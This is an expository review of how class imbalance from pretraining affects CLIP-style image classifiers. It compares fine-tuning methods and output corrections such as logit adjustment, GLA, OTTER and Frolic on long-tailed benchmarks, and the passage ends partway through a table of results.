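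In a set of aircraft images, the classes are equally large, so any imbalance in CLIP's predictions is an error. Always keeping the original predictions there lowered average accuracy by 5.26 points compared with the full system, which uses a test to choose between keeping the predictions and evening them out. In SUN, a set of scene photographs, the classes differ in size, and always evening out the predictions lowered it by 4.07 points. The test led to the better choice on both datasets. On a third dataset, of human actions, the choice varied from stage to stage, and accuracy was 0.18 points higher than with the better fixed choice. Tang and colleagues conclude that the test mainly protects against choosing wrongly.

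The test makes one decision for a group of classes, so neither option is right if some names are poor and the class sizes also differ. The test also relies on images of the same class lying close together in CLIP's feature space, which is least likely for the classes that CLIP represents poorly.

Name bias, as Tang and colleagues define it, can itself result from rarity in the pretraining data, because CLIP learns little about a name that few captions contain. Parashar and colleagues found "ATM" about ten times as often in LAION's captions as its synonym "cash machine". An estimate of q may therefore change when the user switches from one name to the other, even though the number of cash machines in the pretraining images stays the same. Repeating the estimate with several names for each class would show how much it depends on the wording.

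## How much of the skew survives fine-tuning

A zero-shot classifier depends entirely on its pretraining, but a fine-tuned model also learns from labelled images for the task. If all classes are about equally common in those images, fine-tuning should weaken any bias toward particular classes from pretraining.

Zhu and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, whose training set is nearly balanced. They fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 end to end, updating all the parameters of the image network and the classifier. The table gives accuracy for each third of the classes, with the classes sorted by estimated pretraining prior.

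| Model | Head third | Middle third | Tail third | Head minus tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 78.0% | 69.8% | 57.2% | 20.8 |
| Fine-tuned end to end | 83.6% | 83.0% | 77.3% | 6.3 |
| WiSE-FT | 85.3% | 83.7% | 76.4% | 8.9 |

Fine-tuning removed about 70% of the accuracy gap between the head and tail thirds, raising the tail by 20.1 points and the head by 5.6. The middle third ended almost level with the head, so nearly all of the remaining gap comes from the classes with the lowest estimates.

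WiSE-FT, in the last row, averages the parameters of the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_zero-shot + α · θ_fine-tuned.

Zero-shot models are more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images, such as sketches, and the averaging is meant to keep some of that ability. On ImageNet it raised overall accuracy from 81.3% to 81.7%, but accuracy fell by 0.9 points on the tail third of classes and rose by 1.7 on the head third. Averaging probably restores some of the zero-shot model's bias toward certain classes along with its strengths.

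### Whether the remaining gap is inherited

The remaining 6.3-point gap could be left over from pretraining, or the classes in the tail third could be hard for any model. The grouping cannot distinguish these explanations, because the estimated prior depends on CLIP's own mistakes. Zhu and colleagues do not report results for a network of the same design trained from scratch on ImageNet and scored on the same thirds. That network would inherit nothing from pretraining, so a similar gap would suggest that the tail classes are harder in themselves.

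Chen and colleagues partly tested whether the accuracy gap between classes is inherited from CLIP's pretraining. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet-LT, a reduced ImageNet with between 5 and 1,280 training images per class, and sorted the classes by CLIP's estimated prior. Accuracy showed no downward trend toward the classes that CLIP predicts too rarely. This suggests that much of the gap is inherited, since those classes are not especially hard for a network trained without CLIP's data. But a ResNet-50 trained on so few images is much less accurate than a fine-tuned CLIP model, and its other errors could easily hide a small difference in difficulty.

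An inherited gap doesn't have to come from rarity either. CLIP's fine-tuning usually starts from the text vectors of the class names, while the ResNet-50 learns from class labels and never uses the names. A misleading name would therefore lower CLIP's accuracy but not the ResNet-50's.

### When the fine-tuning data are skewed too

The labelled data used for fine-tuning are often long-tailed too. Besides ImageNet-LT, researchers mostly study Places365-LT, which has 5 to 4,980 images for each of 365 kinds of scenes, and iNaturalist 2018, which has 2 to 1,000 images for each species. The test sets are balanced. Researchers usually call a class a head class if it has more than 100 downstream training images and a tail class if it has fewer than 20.

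The ranking of classes from head to tail in a downstream dataset has little to do with the pretraining data. In Chen and colleagues' tests, zero-shot CLIP had 67.9% accuracy on the head classes of ImageNet-LT and 66.0% on the tail classes. On Places365-LT, it was more accurate on the tail classes (45.5%) than on the head classes (36.6%).

Pretraining greatly reduces the harm to accuracy on classes that are rare in the downstream data. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, compared their method LIFT, which fine-tunes CLIP, with a network of the same design trained from scratch on ImageNet-LT. LIFT was 6.6 points more accurate on the downstream head classes and 30.5 points more accurate on the tail classes (71.5% against 41.0%). Newer methods without CLIP have not matched LIFT's tail accuracy. *Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition*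 (2026) reports 38.07% on the tail classes as an improvement on earlier results with a smaller network. *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance* (2023) found that pretraining helps considerably more when the downstream data are severely skewed than when they are balanced.

LIFT keeps CLIP's image network frozen and trains small modules alongside it. Roughly, where a layer computes Wx, the modified layer computes

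Wx + α · ABx,

where W stays fixed and A and B are narrow matrices. With 768 features and an inner width of 32, A and B have 49,152 entries together, while a full 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824. On ImageNet-LT, the modules have 0.62 million parameters, compared with about 86 million in the whole image network.

The training loss includes the downstream prior s. For an image of class y, it is

−log [ exp(z_y + log s(y)) / Σ_k exp(z_k + log s(k)) ].

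During training, the added term accounts for how common each class is, so the logits don't have to. The model drops the term at test time. The classifier also starts from CLIP's text vectors for the class names instead of random values. The table shows the effect of adding these parts one at a time, with ImageNet-LT classes grouped by their number of downstream training examples.

| Training method | Head | Medium | Tail |
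|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier on frozen CLIP features | 82.6% | 56.7% | 13.8% |
| With small trainable modules | 84.7% | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| With the logit-adjusted loss as well | 79.7% | 74.7% | 61.7% |
| With class names as the starting point as well | 80.2% | 76.1% | 71.5% |

The adjusted loss nearly doubled accuracy on the tail classes and lowered it by five points on the head classes. Using the class names added almost another ten points in the tail. A class with five labelled images gains a lot from what CLIP learned about its name during pretraining.

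### Light and heavy fine-tuning

LIFT changes few parameters because Shi and colleagues found that changing all of them harms the downstream tail classes. The next table compares several ways of fine-tuning on ImageNet-LT. All the models average their predictions over five crops of each test image, which adds about one point to LIFT's overall accuracy. The fine-tuned models all start from the class names.

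| What training changes | Head | Medium | Tail | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (zero-shot CLIP) | 69.2% | 67.6% | 67.7% | 68.3% |
| The classifier | 77.6% | 73.7% | 68.0% | 74.4% |
| All parameters | 82.2% | 73.9% | 53.8% | 74.4% |
| A small, arbitrary selection of existing parameters | 80.9% | 76.9% | 72.2% | 77.8% |
| Small added modules (LIFT) | 81.3% | 77.4% | 73.4% | 78.3% |

Full fine-tuning lowered tail-class accuracy by 13.9 points compared with no fine-tuning, even with the logit-adjusted loss. Training a small set of arbitrarily chosen parameters worked nearly as well as training purpose-built modules, so keeping the number of changed parameters small seems to matter more than which ones are changed.

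Shi and colleagues explain the loss by looking at how images of a class spread around the class's average in feature space. After full fine-tuning, the training images of tail classes no longer had the same spread as the test images, a typical sign of overfitting. This breaks the label shift assumption behind logit adjustment. For a feature vector v, they define

ζ(y) = P_train(v | y) / P_test(v | y),

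which equals 1 if the assumption holds. When it does not, the training posterior contains an extra factor ζ(y), and subtracting log s(y) leaves log ζ(y) in place.

If ζ(y) were about the same for all images of a class, it would act like another per-class offset, and offsets fitted to held-out images could remove it. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024) found something similar in models fine-tuned on only some of their classes. These models seemed to forget the other classes because their logits were badly calibrated, but their ability to recognise those classes had often improved. Some of the drop from 67.7% to 53.8% may therefore be prediction bias, and a search for the best offsets would show how much.

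The number of trained parameters only partly explains how much of the skew survives. Zhu and colleagues used an older CLIP network, a ResNet-50, and subtracted the downstream prior after training. On ImageNet-LT, overall accuracy was 64.9% with full fine-tuning, 62.9% with prompt tuning, which trains only the text input for the class names, and 52.3% with training only the classifier. On the downstream tail classes, prompt tuning did slightly better than full fine-tuning (58.7% versus 56.9%), and training only the classifier was again the worst, at 46.4%.

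On ImageNet-LT, WiSE-FT had the opposite effect from the one it had on balanced data. It reached 61.1% on the tail classes, compared with 36.2% for ordinary full fine-tuning. These classes are rare in the fine-tuning data, but zero-shot CLIP has no particular bias against them. Mixing in the zero-shot model can therefore help classes that are rare in the fine-tuning data while harming those that CLIP is biased against.

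*Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2025) notes that research has since moved towards lightweight fine-tuning methods. In *LIFT+*, Shi, Wei and Li (2025) repeated the comparison with corrected code and a separate search for the best learning rate for full fine-tuning. Without averaging over crops, full fine-tuning reached 71.6% accuracy on ImageNet-LT, and training only the classifier reached 73.6%. Their revised method matched LIFT's 77.0% with 5 passes through the data instead of 10.

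Even light fine-tuning of CLIP can turn correct zero-shot predictions into errors. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) found in *CUE* that LIFT did this to many predictions, especially on downstream tail classes, and that most of these errors were confusions with related classes. They attribute the errors to using a single label per image, which trains the model to separate similar classes even when one of them has very few examples. Their method adds a loss that also treats related classes as partly correct. For each image, these are the five wrong classes that zero-shot CLIP scores as most similar, plus related classes listed by a language model.

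On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy on the tail classes from 74.3% to 82.0%. The choice of related classes mattered, since CLIP's five most similar classes alone gave 81.6% and five random ones gave 75.0%. On ImageNet-LT the gain was much smaller, from 71.5% to 73.0% on the tail classes and from 77.0% to 77.4% overall.

The damage can also occur in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. According to *Fine-Tuning Impairs the Balancedness of Foundation Models in Long-tailed Personalized Federated Learning* (2026), simple fine-tuning on severely skewed data left the shared model less balanced across classes than zero-shot CLIP.

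### Sorting the same classes in two ways

These results concern classes that are rare in the fine-tuning data. To see what happens to the pretraining skew, Chen and colleagues grouped the classes twice, by downstream training count and by estimated pretraining prior. For the second grouping, they put the top 30% of classes in the head, the next 30% in the middle and the remaining 40% in the tail. The table shows the accuracy of a lightly fine-tuned CLIP model after logit adjustment for the downstream prior.

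| Dataset and ranking | Head | Medium | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT, by downstream training count | 79.7% | 76.2% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet-LT, by estimated pretraining prior | 88.1% | 77.9% | 65.3% |
| Places365-LT, by downstream training count | 50.4% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| Places365-LT, by estimated pretraining prior | 67.7% | 49.6% | 37.2% |

On Places365-LT, the adjustment entirely removed the disadvantage of downstream tail classes, but a gap of 30.6 points remained between head and tail classes ranked by estimated prior. The same gap was 22.8 points on ImageNet-LT. Chen and colleagues conclude that the skew inherited from pretraining (parameter imbalance) matters more than the skew of the fine-tuning data (data imbalance).

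The size of these gaps is weak evidence for that conclusion, because sorting classes by CLIP's own outputs exaggerates the effect of the pretraining prior. The change from the zero-shot model is better evidence. Zero-shot CLIP, with the estimated prior subtracted from its logits, had a gap of 29.8 points on ImageNet-LT and 38.8 on Places365-LT. Fine-tuning removed only about a quarter of the gap on ImageNet-LT and a fifth on Places365-LT, compared with 70% in Zhu and colleagues' experiment on the full ImageNet.

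The amount of labelled data may explain much of this difference, since ImageNet-LT has about 116,000 training images and the full ImageNet set has 1.28 million. Chen and colleagues suggest that light fine-tuning also contributes, because it freezes the pretrained parameters and so preserves their bias along with their knowledge. If so, light fine-tuning, which best protects downstream tail classes, also best preserves the inherited skew. Testing this would require comparing light and full fine-tuning on the same images, with the classes sorted by the same prior. The two studies also grouped the classes differently, so their percentages are only roughly comparable.

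Combining the two rankings gives nine groups. On Places365-LT, accuracy was lowest for classes in the tail of both. Logit adjustment lowered accuracy on classes that were common downstream but had a low estimated prior, because it corrects only for the downstream class frequencies, s, and not for the estimated pretraining prior, q. These classes' many training images had partly offset CLIP's bias against them, and the adjustment removed that advantage.

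Another experiment suggests a smaller role for the inherited skew. Chen and colleagues drew downstream training sets from Places365 whose class-frequency ranking either matched the estimated pretraining ranking or reversed it. Overall accuracy was 50.8% when the two skews matched, 51.2% when they were opposed and 53.6% with balanced downstream data. Reversing the downstream skew thus raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, while removing it raised accuracy by at least 2.4. Overall accuracy can hide changes in individual classes, though, since gains on underrepresented scenes can cancel losses on the others.

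Fine-tuning also makes models with different pretraining data more alike. On Places365-LT, the zero-shot accuracies of CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP differed by an average of 10 to 12 points per scene, and light fine-tuning reduced this to 3.0 to 3.5 points. Most of the effects specific to one pretraining dataset evidently disappear. The large accuracy gap that remains between head and tail scenes, grouped by estimated prior, must therefore be mostly common to the three models. It could come from a skew that all web data share, or from scenes that are hard to tell apart.

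### Why adding the estimated prior to the loss fails

Chen and colleagues tried to correct the inherited skew by adding the estimated log q(y) to the training loss, alongside the log s(y) term that corrects the downstream skew. They then trained a new classifier on the resulting features. On ImageNet-LT, accuracy in the three groups by estimated prior was 88.05%, 77.93% and 65.32%, nearly the same as the 88.07%, 77.92% and 65.32% obtained by subtracting only the downstream prior. They conclude that inherited imbalance is fundamentally different from downstream imbalance and that adjusting the logits in training cannot fix the inherited kind.

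The mathematics predicts this failure whatever the nature of the inherited bias. An offset in the loss corrects the label prior of the images on which the loss is computed, and those images follow s. Suppose the fine-tuning data contain equally many beavers and otters, the estimated pretraining prior is (0.8, 0.2), and a blurred photograph could equally well show either animal. Training makes the model's output correct with the offset included:

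softmax(z + log q) = (0.5, 0.5).

Without the offset, the same logits give probabilities proportional to 0.5 / 0.8 and 0.5 / 0.2, or (0.2, 0.8). The model now predicts otters, and would do so even if its pretraining had been balanced. The new classifier removes this artificial bias along with any direct effect of the offset, which can then matter only through the features. The experiment shows that the features hardly changed, but it doesn't show whether offsets applied after training could reduce the gap.

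In Chen and colleagues' nearest-neighbour test, adding the estimated prior changed the features as little as ordinary logit adjustment had. Overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT was 71.26% with the estimated prior and 71.36% without it. In a further experiment, training the network with the ordinary loss and only the classifier with the adjusted loss gave 76.8% accuracy, close to the 77.1% from using the adjusted loss throughout. This is further evidence that logit adjustment works mainly through the classifier.

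The nearest-neighbour test is less informative about the inherited skew because Chen and colleagues grouped its results by the number of downstream training examples per class. To find out whether CLIP poorly represents classes that were rare in pretraining, one would have to group the results by each class's pretraining prior, preferably one counted from the pretraining data.

### Backdoor adjustment

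Chen and colleagues' remedy assumes that a model with skewed pretraining learns only part of what identifies a class. In one of their examples, a fine-tuned OpenCLIP model relied mostly on a dog's head and a MetaCLIP model on its body. A model that relies on the head will fail when something hides the head. In causal inference, the part a model has learned is called a confounder, a common cause that distorts the relation between image and label.

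A standard way to remove a confounder's influence is backdoor adjustment, which averages over its possible values c:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) · P(c).

The symbol do(x) means that one sets x by intervention, which cuts its link to the confounder. Nobody can list every partial view of every class, so Chen and colleagues let three pretrained models stand for three values of c and give each the same weight. The formula becomes

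P(y | do(x)) ≈ [P_CLIP(y | x) + P_OpenCLIP(y | x) + P_MetaCLIP(y | x)] / 3.

Fine-tuning each model with the logit-adjusted loss and averaging the outputs reached 79.57% accuracy on ImageNet-LT (77.0% for LIFT), 53.01% on Places365-LT (51.5% for LIFT) and 82.01% on iNaturalist (79.1% for LIFT). This takes three times as much computation as one model.

Averaging several models, or ensembling, usually improves accuracy because the models make different mistakes, so the gain needs no causal explanation. The results on ImageNet-LT, with classes grouped by their number of downstream training examples, look much like those of an ordinary ensemble.

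| Models averaged | Head | Medium | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.25% | 76.05% | 71.53% |
| MetaCLIP | 80.45% | 77.06% | 72.64% |
| CLIP and MetaCLIP | 81.86% | 78.26% | 74.33% |
| CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP | 82.21% | 78.75% | 74.99% |

Together, the three models made 9% fewer errors than MetaCLIP, the best single model, on head classes, 7% fewer on medium classes and 9% fewer on tail classes. Accuracy rose by more percentage points on tail classes mainly because there were more errors to remove.

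On Places365-LT, the method raised accuracy on classes with a low estimated pretraining prior by 1.3 to 1.5 points over a single model, depending on their downstream frequency. Overall accuracy rose by about 1.5 points, so these classes gained no more than the rest, and the gap inherited from pretraining must have stayed nearly the same.

Chen and colleagues also tested the confounder with generated pictures of animals and vehicles. A small network trained mostly on one of two parts of each object, such as a dog's head, did worse on a test set with both parts in equal numbers. This confirms that such training produces a one-sided classifier, but it doesn't show that rarity in the pretraining data causes models to learn classes this way.

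A better test of whether differences in pretraining data cause the gain would compare the three-model ensemble with an ensemble of three copies of one pretrained model, fine-tuned with different random seeds. If the copies gained as much, the gain would not depend on those differences. Even averaging predictions over five crops of each image, which takes relatively little compute, raises LIFT's accuracy on ImageNet-LT to 78.3% and halves the three-model ensemble's lead. Averaging models with different pretraining may still be a good way to improve accuracy, but there is little evidence that it removes the skew they share.

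### Tasks far from the pretraining data

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to recognize classes it rarely identified correctly before. Zero-shot CLIP was right on only about 4% of iNaturalist's test images, and fine-tuning with LIFT raised this to 79.1%. LIFT was more accurate on the downstream tail species (81.1%) than on the head species (72.4%). A model's features can therefore be useful for a class despite very low zero-shot accuracy, at least when hundreds of thousands of labelled photographs are available for training.

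The features can fall short when the images look nothing like web photographs. *SciLT* (Chen and Su, 2026) includes a control that is missing for ImageNet, a small ResNet-18 trained from scratch, and compares it with lightly fine-tuned CLIP, using the logit-adjusted loss for both. The table gives the mean per-class accuracy.

| Images | ResNet-18 from scratch | Fine-tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 95.8% | 98.2% |
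| Skin disease (ISIC) | 65.9% | 72.4% |
| Chest X-rays (NIH-Chest) | 24.6% | 20.8% |

On chest X-rays, the network trained from scratch did better on most classes, with either loss. On the X-ray classes with the fewest training images, CLIP's next-to-last layer scored 14.2% and its last layer 11.3%. Chen and Su suggest that the last layer loses information needed to classify these images. This is a mismatch between web photographs and X-rays, and it could occur even if the pretraining classes were perfectly balanced.

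## Correcting a model's outputs

Adding the estimated pretraining prior to the training loss barely changed the gap between the classes CLIP is biased towards and those it is biased against. Users can instead subtract the logarithm of the estimated prior from a trained model's logits. This takes almost no computation and can reduce prediction bias, but it cannot repair weak representation because it does not change the network.

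### Gains from subtracting the estimated prior

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of this subtraction on zero-shot CLIP models without any fine-tuning.

| Network and test | Zero-shot | With log q subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, mean of 11 datasets | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 63.2% | 65.6% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 68.3% | 69.4% |
| ViT-L/14, ImageNet | 75.6% | 76.4% |

For the 11 datasets, they estimated q with the fixed-point method from 16 labelled images per class. The gains ranged from 0.7 points on food to 6.4 on satellite images. For the three ImageNet rows, they estimated q only once, with ViT-B/32, which may be why that network gained the most.

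The comparison favours the corrected models because they used labelled images, 16 per class or 16,000 in total on ImageNet, and the zero-shot models used none. With the same number of labels, CoOp, which learns a better prompt from labelled images, raised the ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 59.8% to 61.9%, the same accuracy as subtracting q.

On specialised subjects, the same labels can raise accuracy much more when used to train a classifier than when used to set an offset. Shin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *OTTER*, trained a new classifier on frozen CLIP features with ten labelled images per class. Accuracy on satellite images rose from 32.9% to 74.6%. This gain of almost 42 points is far larger than the 6.4 points from an offset, although the two results come from different networks.

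The gain is also small compared with the 20.8-point gap between the head and tail thirds of ImageNet classes, ranked by estimated prior. If the 1.1-point rise in overall accuracy came entirely from the tail third, accuracy there would rise by 3.3 points, and the gap would still be 17.5 points. The correction could narrow the gap further by lowering accuracy in the head, but Chen, Qin and colleagues found a gap of 29.8 points between their head and tail groups after such a correction. Most of the gap evidently has causes that an offset cannot remove.

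### Generalized Logit Adjustment

Fine-tuning raises accuracy far more than an offset does, and the zero-shot model often makes different mistakes from the fine-tuned one. Zhu and colleagues therefore combine the two. Their method, Generalized Logit Adjustment (GLA), adds the two models' logits and subtracts both log priors. With z for the zero-shot logits and e for the fine-tuned ones, the score for class y is

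z_y + e_y − log q(y) − log s(y),

where s is the downstream training prior. The derivation treats the two sets of logits as two pieces of evidence about the image. Bayes' rule gives

P_t(y | z, e) ∝ P(z, e | y) · t(y).

If z and e are independent of each other within each class, P(z, e | y) splits into P(z | y) · P(e | y). Under label shift, the first factor is the same in the pretraining data and the second is the same in the fine-tuning data. Applying Bayes' rule to each factor then leads to

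P_t(y | z, e) ∝ [P_q(y | z) / q(y)] · [P_s(y | e) / s(y)] · t(y).

Taking logarithms gives the GLA score plus log t(y), which drops out if the target is balanced.

Suppose that beavers make up 80% of the relevant pretraining images and half of the fine-tuning images. For one photograph, the zero-shot model gives "beaver" a probability of 0.7 and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.6. Multiplying the probabilities without a correction favours "beaver" by 0.42 to 0.12. With the correction, the products are

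- beaver: (0.7 / 0.8) · (0.6 / 0.5) = 1.05
- otter: (0.3 / 0.2) · (0.4 / 0.5) = 1.20

GLA therefore answers "otter", although each model on its own answers "beaver". The zero-shot model's 0.7 for "beaver" is below its prior of 0.8, so it counts as evidence for an otter. The fine-tuned model's evidence for a beaver is too weak to outweigh it.

Zhu and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the two models' outputs has a lower error on the target data. This is because the formula gives the target posterior, and always choosing the most probable class minimises the error. The result holds only if four premises are true.

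GLA assumes that the outputs of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models are independent once the class is known. Zhu and colleagues support this with the earlier finding that the two models make diverse predictions, which is a much weaker property. The fine-tuned model starts from the zero-shot model's parameters, and a blurred photograph is likely to cause errors in both. When the models share evidence, GLA counts it twice. In the example, the zero-shot output multiplies the odds of an otter by 1.7. If the fine-tuned model only repeated this evidence, GLA would multiply the odds by 2.9. In a river with 30% otters, the odds start at 0.43, so the correct result is 0.73 and the answer should be "beaver". GLA, including its term for the target prior, would arrive at 1.26 and answer "otter".

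**Calibration.** Each model's probabilities must be correct for its own training data. An overconfident model has logits that are too large, so it outweighs the other in the sum. Zhu and colleagues checked this on ImageNet by varying the weights of the two corrected models. Equal weights worked best, as the theory predicts, so the two models' confidence was apparently well matched on that dataset.

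The label shift assumption requires images of a class to look the same in the target data as in both training sets. Sketches can violate this assumption for the zero-shot model, and overfitting to a rare class's few training images can violate it for the fine-tuned model.

The correction requires known priors. The user can count s but has to estimate q. With an estimate q̂, the corrected score still contains log q(y) − log q̂(y), which favours every class whose share q̂ underestimates. The user must also know the target prior, which the usual form of GLA assumes is uniform across classes.

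None of the premises holds exactly in practice, so GLA has to be judged by its results. With ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, its accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 81.3% for the fine-tuned model and 81.7% for WiSE-FT, which averages the two models' parameters. In the tail third of classes by estimated prior, GLA's accuracy was 78.7% or 78.8%, depending on the estimator of q, and WiSE-FT's was 76.4%. GLA avoids the harm that WiSE-FT does to these classes, but it doesn't narrow the gap between head and tail, because it raised accuracy by a similar amount in every third. The gap was 6.3 points after fine-tuning and 6.4 to 6.6 points with GLA.

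GLA helps more when there are few labelled images. Averaged over 11 datasets, it was 4.1 points more accurate than CoOp with one labelled image per class and 1.9 points more accurate with 16. It also kept more of CLIP's ability to recognise unfamiliar kinds of images than CoOp did. After tuning on ImageNet photographs, GLA had 36.5% accuracy on sketches of the same classes and CoOp had 32.5%, compared with 35.5% for the zero-shot model.

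The next table gives overall accuracy after fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on long-tailed data. The "s only" columns use the fine-tuned model alone, with log s subtracted.

| What fine-tuning changes | ImageNet-LT, s only | ImageNet-LT, GLA | Places365-LT, s only | Places365-LT, GLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier | 52.3% | 62.2% | 34.9% | 41.1% |
| The prompt | 62.9% | 67.8% | 41.5% | 47.2% |
| All parameters | 64.9% | 68.2% | 39.3% | 46.1% |

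Much of this gain must come from adding a second model, whatever its bias. In the first row, the fine-tuned classifier is less accurate than zero-shot CLIP, which has 59.8% accuracy on ImageNet with the same network. To isolate the effect of the priors, Zhu and colleagues also added the logits without subtracting anything. The plain sum was less accurate than GLA on all 11 few-shot datasets and at the weightings they tried on ImageNet, so the subtraction also contributes.

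### Matching known class totals with OTTER

GLA has to estimate q and usually assumes an even target. Shin and colleagues' method, OTTER, reverses these requirements. The user supplies the target prior t and a batch of unlabelled images, and the method assigns the labels so that the class totals match t. It doesn't need q at all. For n images and K classes, it works as follows:

1. Set the cost of assigning image i to class j to C_ij = −log P(j | x_i), so that improbable labels are expensive.
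2. Find the table of non-negative numbers γ_ij with the lowest total cost, Σ γ_ij · C_ij, such that each row adds up to 1/n and column j adds up to t(j).
3. Give each image the class with the largest entry in its row.

The second step is an optimal transport problem, which originally meant finding the cheapest way to move goods to their destinations. In the example below, the user expects equal numbers of beavers and otters among four photographs.

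| Photograph | Probability of "beaver" | Cost of "beaver" | Cost of "otter" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.00 | Beaver |
| B | 0.85 | 0.16 | 1.90 | Beaver |
| C | 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.20 | Otter |
| D | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.92 | Otter |

The model on its own would label all four animals as beavers. OTTER has to label two of them as otters, and choosing C and D gives the lowest total cost, 2.33. Swapping the labels of B and C would raise it to 3.22. With two classes, the method ranks the photographs by their probability of "beaver" and splits the list where the class counts match the required totals.

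The pretraining prior does not affect which assignment is chosen, because it changes every cost in a column by the same amount. If a bias adds c_j to every cost in column j, the total cost changes by Σ c_j · t(j), since column j of the assignment must add up to t(j). This change is the same for every permitted assignment, so the same one still has the lowest total cost. Shin and colleagues use this to prove that OTTER gives the best possible labels if the model is calibrated, label shift holds and t is correct.

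The proof takes t to be the class shares among the best possible predictions, which can differ from the shares among the animals. Suppose again that the tail is visible in five out of six beaver photographs and the rest look just like otters. In a balanced batch, the best rule is to answer "beaver" only if the tail is visible. This rule labels 42% of the photographs as beavers and is 91.7% accurate. If t is set to 50% beavers instead, OTTER has to relabel some photographs without a visible tail as beavers. Most of those photographs show otters, so accuracy falls to about 86%. Matching the true class totals can therefore reduce accuracy when some images are ambiguous.

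On real images, the benefit outweighed this problem. When Shin and colleagues gave OTTER the true proportion of each class in 17 image datasets, CLIP's accuracy rose on all of them, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. On ImageNet, it rose from 60.2% to 62.9%.

On four text datasets, with BERT, an early language model, the average gain was 15.5 points, but on two of them OTTER was still less accurate than always choosing the more common class. In the set of Amazon reviews, one of the two classes is 19 times as common as the other, so always choosing it would be right about 95% of the time. OTTER raised accuracy from 74.0% to 91.7%. Because its predicted class totals match the true ones, it must make the same number of mistakes in each direction, about 4.2% of all reviews. The rare class makes up only 4.9% of the reviews, so OTTER labels roughly 15% of that class correctly. On a set of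 online comments, always choosing the common class would be right 89% of the time, while OTTER was right 81.4% of the time. On these two datasets, the true target prior provided most of the improvement, and the model could hardly tell the classes apart.

A wrong target prior is costly. Since the labels must match the supplied shares, accuracy cannot exceed

1 − ½ · Σ |t̂(j) − t(j)|,

where t̂ is the supplied prior. Half the sum of the differences is the total variation distance. If the user overstates the share of otters by ten points, at least one in ten animals gets the wrong label. Shin and colleagues moved the supplied shares away from the true ones in small steps, and accuracy generally fell in proportion to the distance.

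They also tried a more realistic setting, in which they estimated the class shares, t, from ten labelled images per class with Lipton, Wang and Smola's method. OTTER was then less accurate than uncorrected zero-shot CLIP on 13 of the 17 image datasets. Accuracy on pets fell from 83.8% to 71.4%. On SUN, which has 397 kinds of scenes, the estimate was a distance of 0.50 from the true shares, and accuracy fell from 47.1% to 25.6%. A user with only a rough estimate of the class shares may do better not to correct the predictions.

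OTTER also needs the whole batch at once. Its variant R-OTTER avoids this by learning one weight per class from OTTER's labels on a separate set of images, then multiplying each class probability for a new image by that class's weight. With the ideal weights, t(j) / q(j), this is ordinary logit adjustment. In Shin and colleagues' tests, R-OTTER was less accurate than the uncorrected model on 8 of the 17 image datasets, so some of OTTER's advantage seems to come from fitting the specific batch it labels.

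### Estimating the correction from unlabelled images

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Zero-Shot Vision Models by Label-Free Prompt Distribution Learning and Bias Correcting*, estimate q without labels. Their method, Frolic, uses the fixed-point equation q = Pq, where column j of P is the mean prediction on images of class j. Frolic groups the images by the model's predicted classes, known as pseudo-labels. It solves for q, subtracts log q from the logits, regroups the images by the corrected predictions, and repeats until q hardly changes. On ImageNet, accuracy stopped improving after six rounds.

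The subtraction alone raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet from 68.7% to 69.7%, about as much as Zhu and colleagues' labelled estimate had. Average accuracy on ten other datasets rose from 65.1% to 68.4%.

Sorting by pseudo-labels hides some of the mistakes that the fixed-point equation depends on. In the beaver example, every photograph the model labels a beaver has a visible tail, and the model assigns "otter" zero probability on these photographs. The only solution of q = Pq is then 100% beavers, although the true share is 80%. Real models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but the estimate can still be too extreme. Replacing the pseudo-labels with true labels raised the full method's average accuracy on 11 datasets from 70.9% to 71.9%, so this error seems modest on the usual benchmarks. The naive estimate, which uses the average prediction on the task's images as the prior,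 gave 69.3%.

The full version of Frolic adds a second classifier that accounts for how widely the images of each class spread around its text vector. This classifier was much more confident than CLIP, so Frolic rescales its logits to match CLIP's average confidence. Subtracting log q from the combined model's logits adds 1.1 points on ImageNet but only 0.7 on the ten other datasets, compared with 3.3 for CLIP alone. The second classifier's scores include a constant for each class, which may already remove part of the bias.

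Frolic needs no labels, but it assumes that the new images are evenly divided among the classes. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Long-Tailed Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, show that this assumption can cause mislabelling when the data are skewed. They studied methods that fine-tune CLIP on its own pseudo-labels. Most of these methods push the pseudo-labels towards equal class totals. If most of the unlabelled photographs show beavers, such a method has to label many beavers as otters, and the model then learns from these errors.

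As a result, accuracy suffers most on the head classes, meaning those most frequent in the unlabelled data. Fine-tuning on skewed data with correct labels has the opposite effect. On one set of aerial photographs, zero-shot CLIP assigned 428 head-class images to tail classes, and after training with CPL, one of the earlier methods, it assigned 1,060.

The researchers varied the imbalance factor of the unlabelled images in nine datasets and kept the test sets unchanged. The table shows mean accuracy for zero-shot CLIP, three of the seven earlier methods, and the researchers' own method, MARS.

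| Method | Factor of 10 | Factor of 20 | Factor of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 59.1% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| CPL | 60.5% | 59.1% | 57.4% |
| CAP | 64.4% | 61.2% | 58.4% |
| microCLIP | 64.0% | 63.2% | 61.7% |
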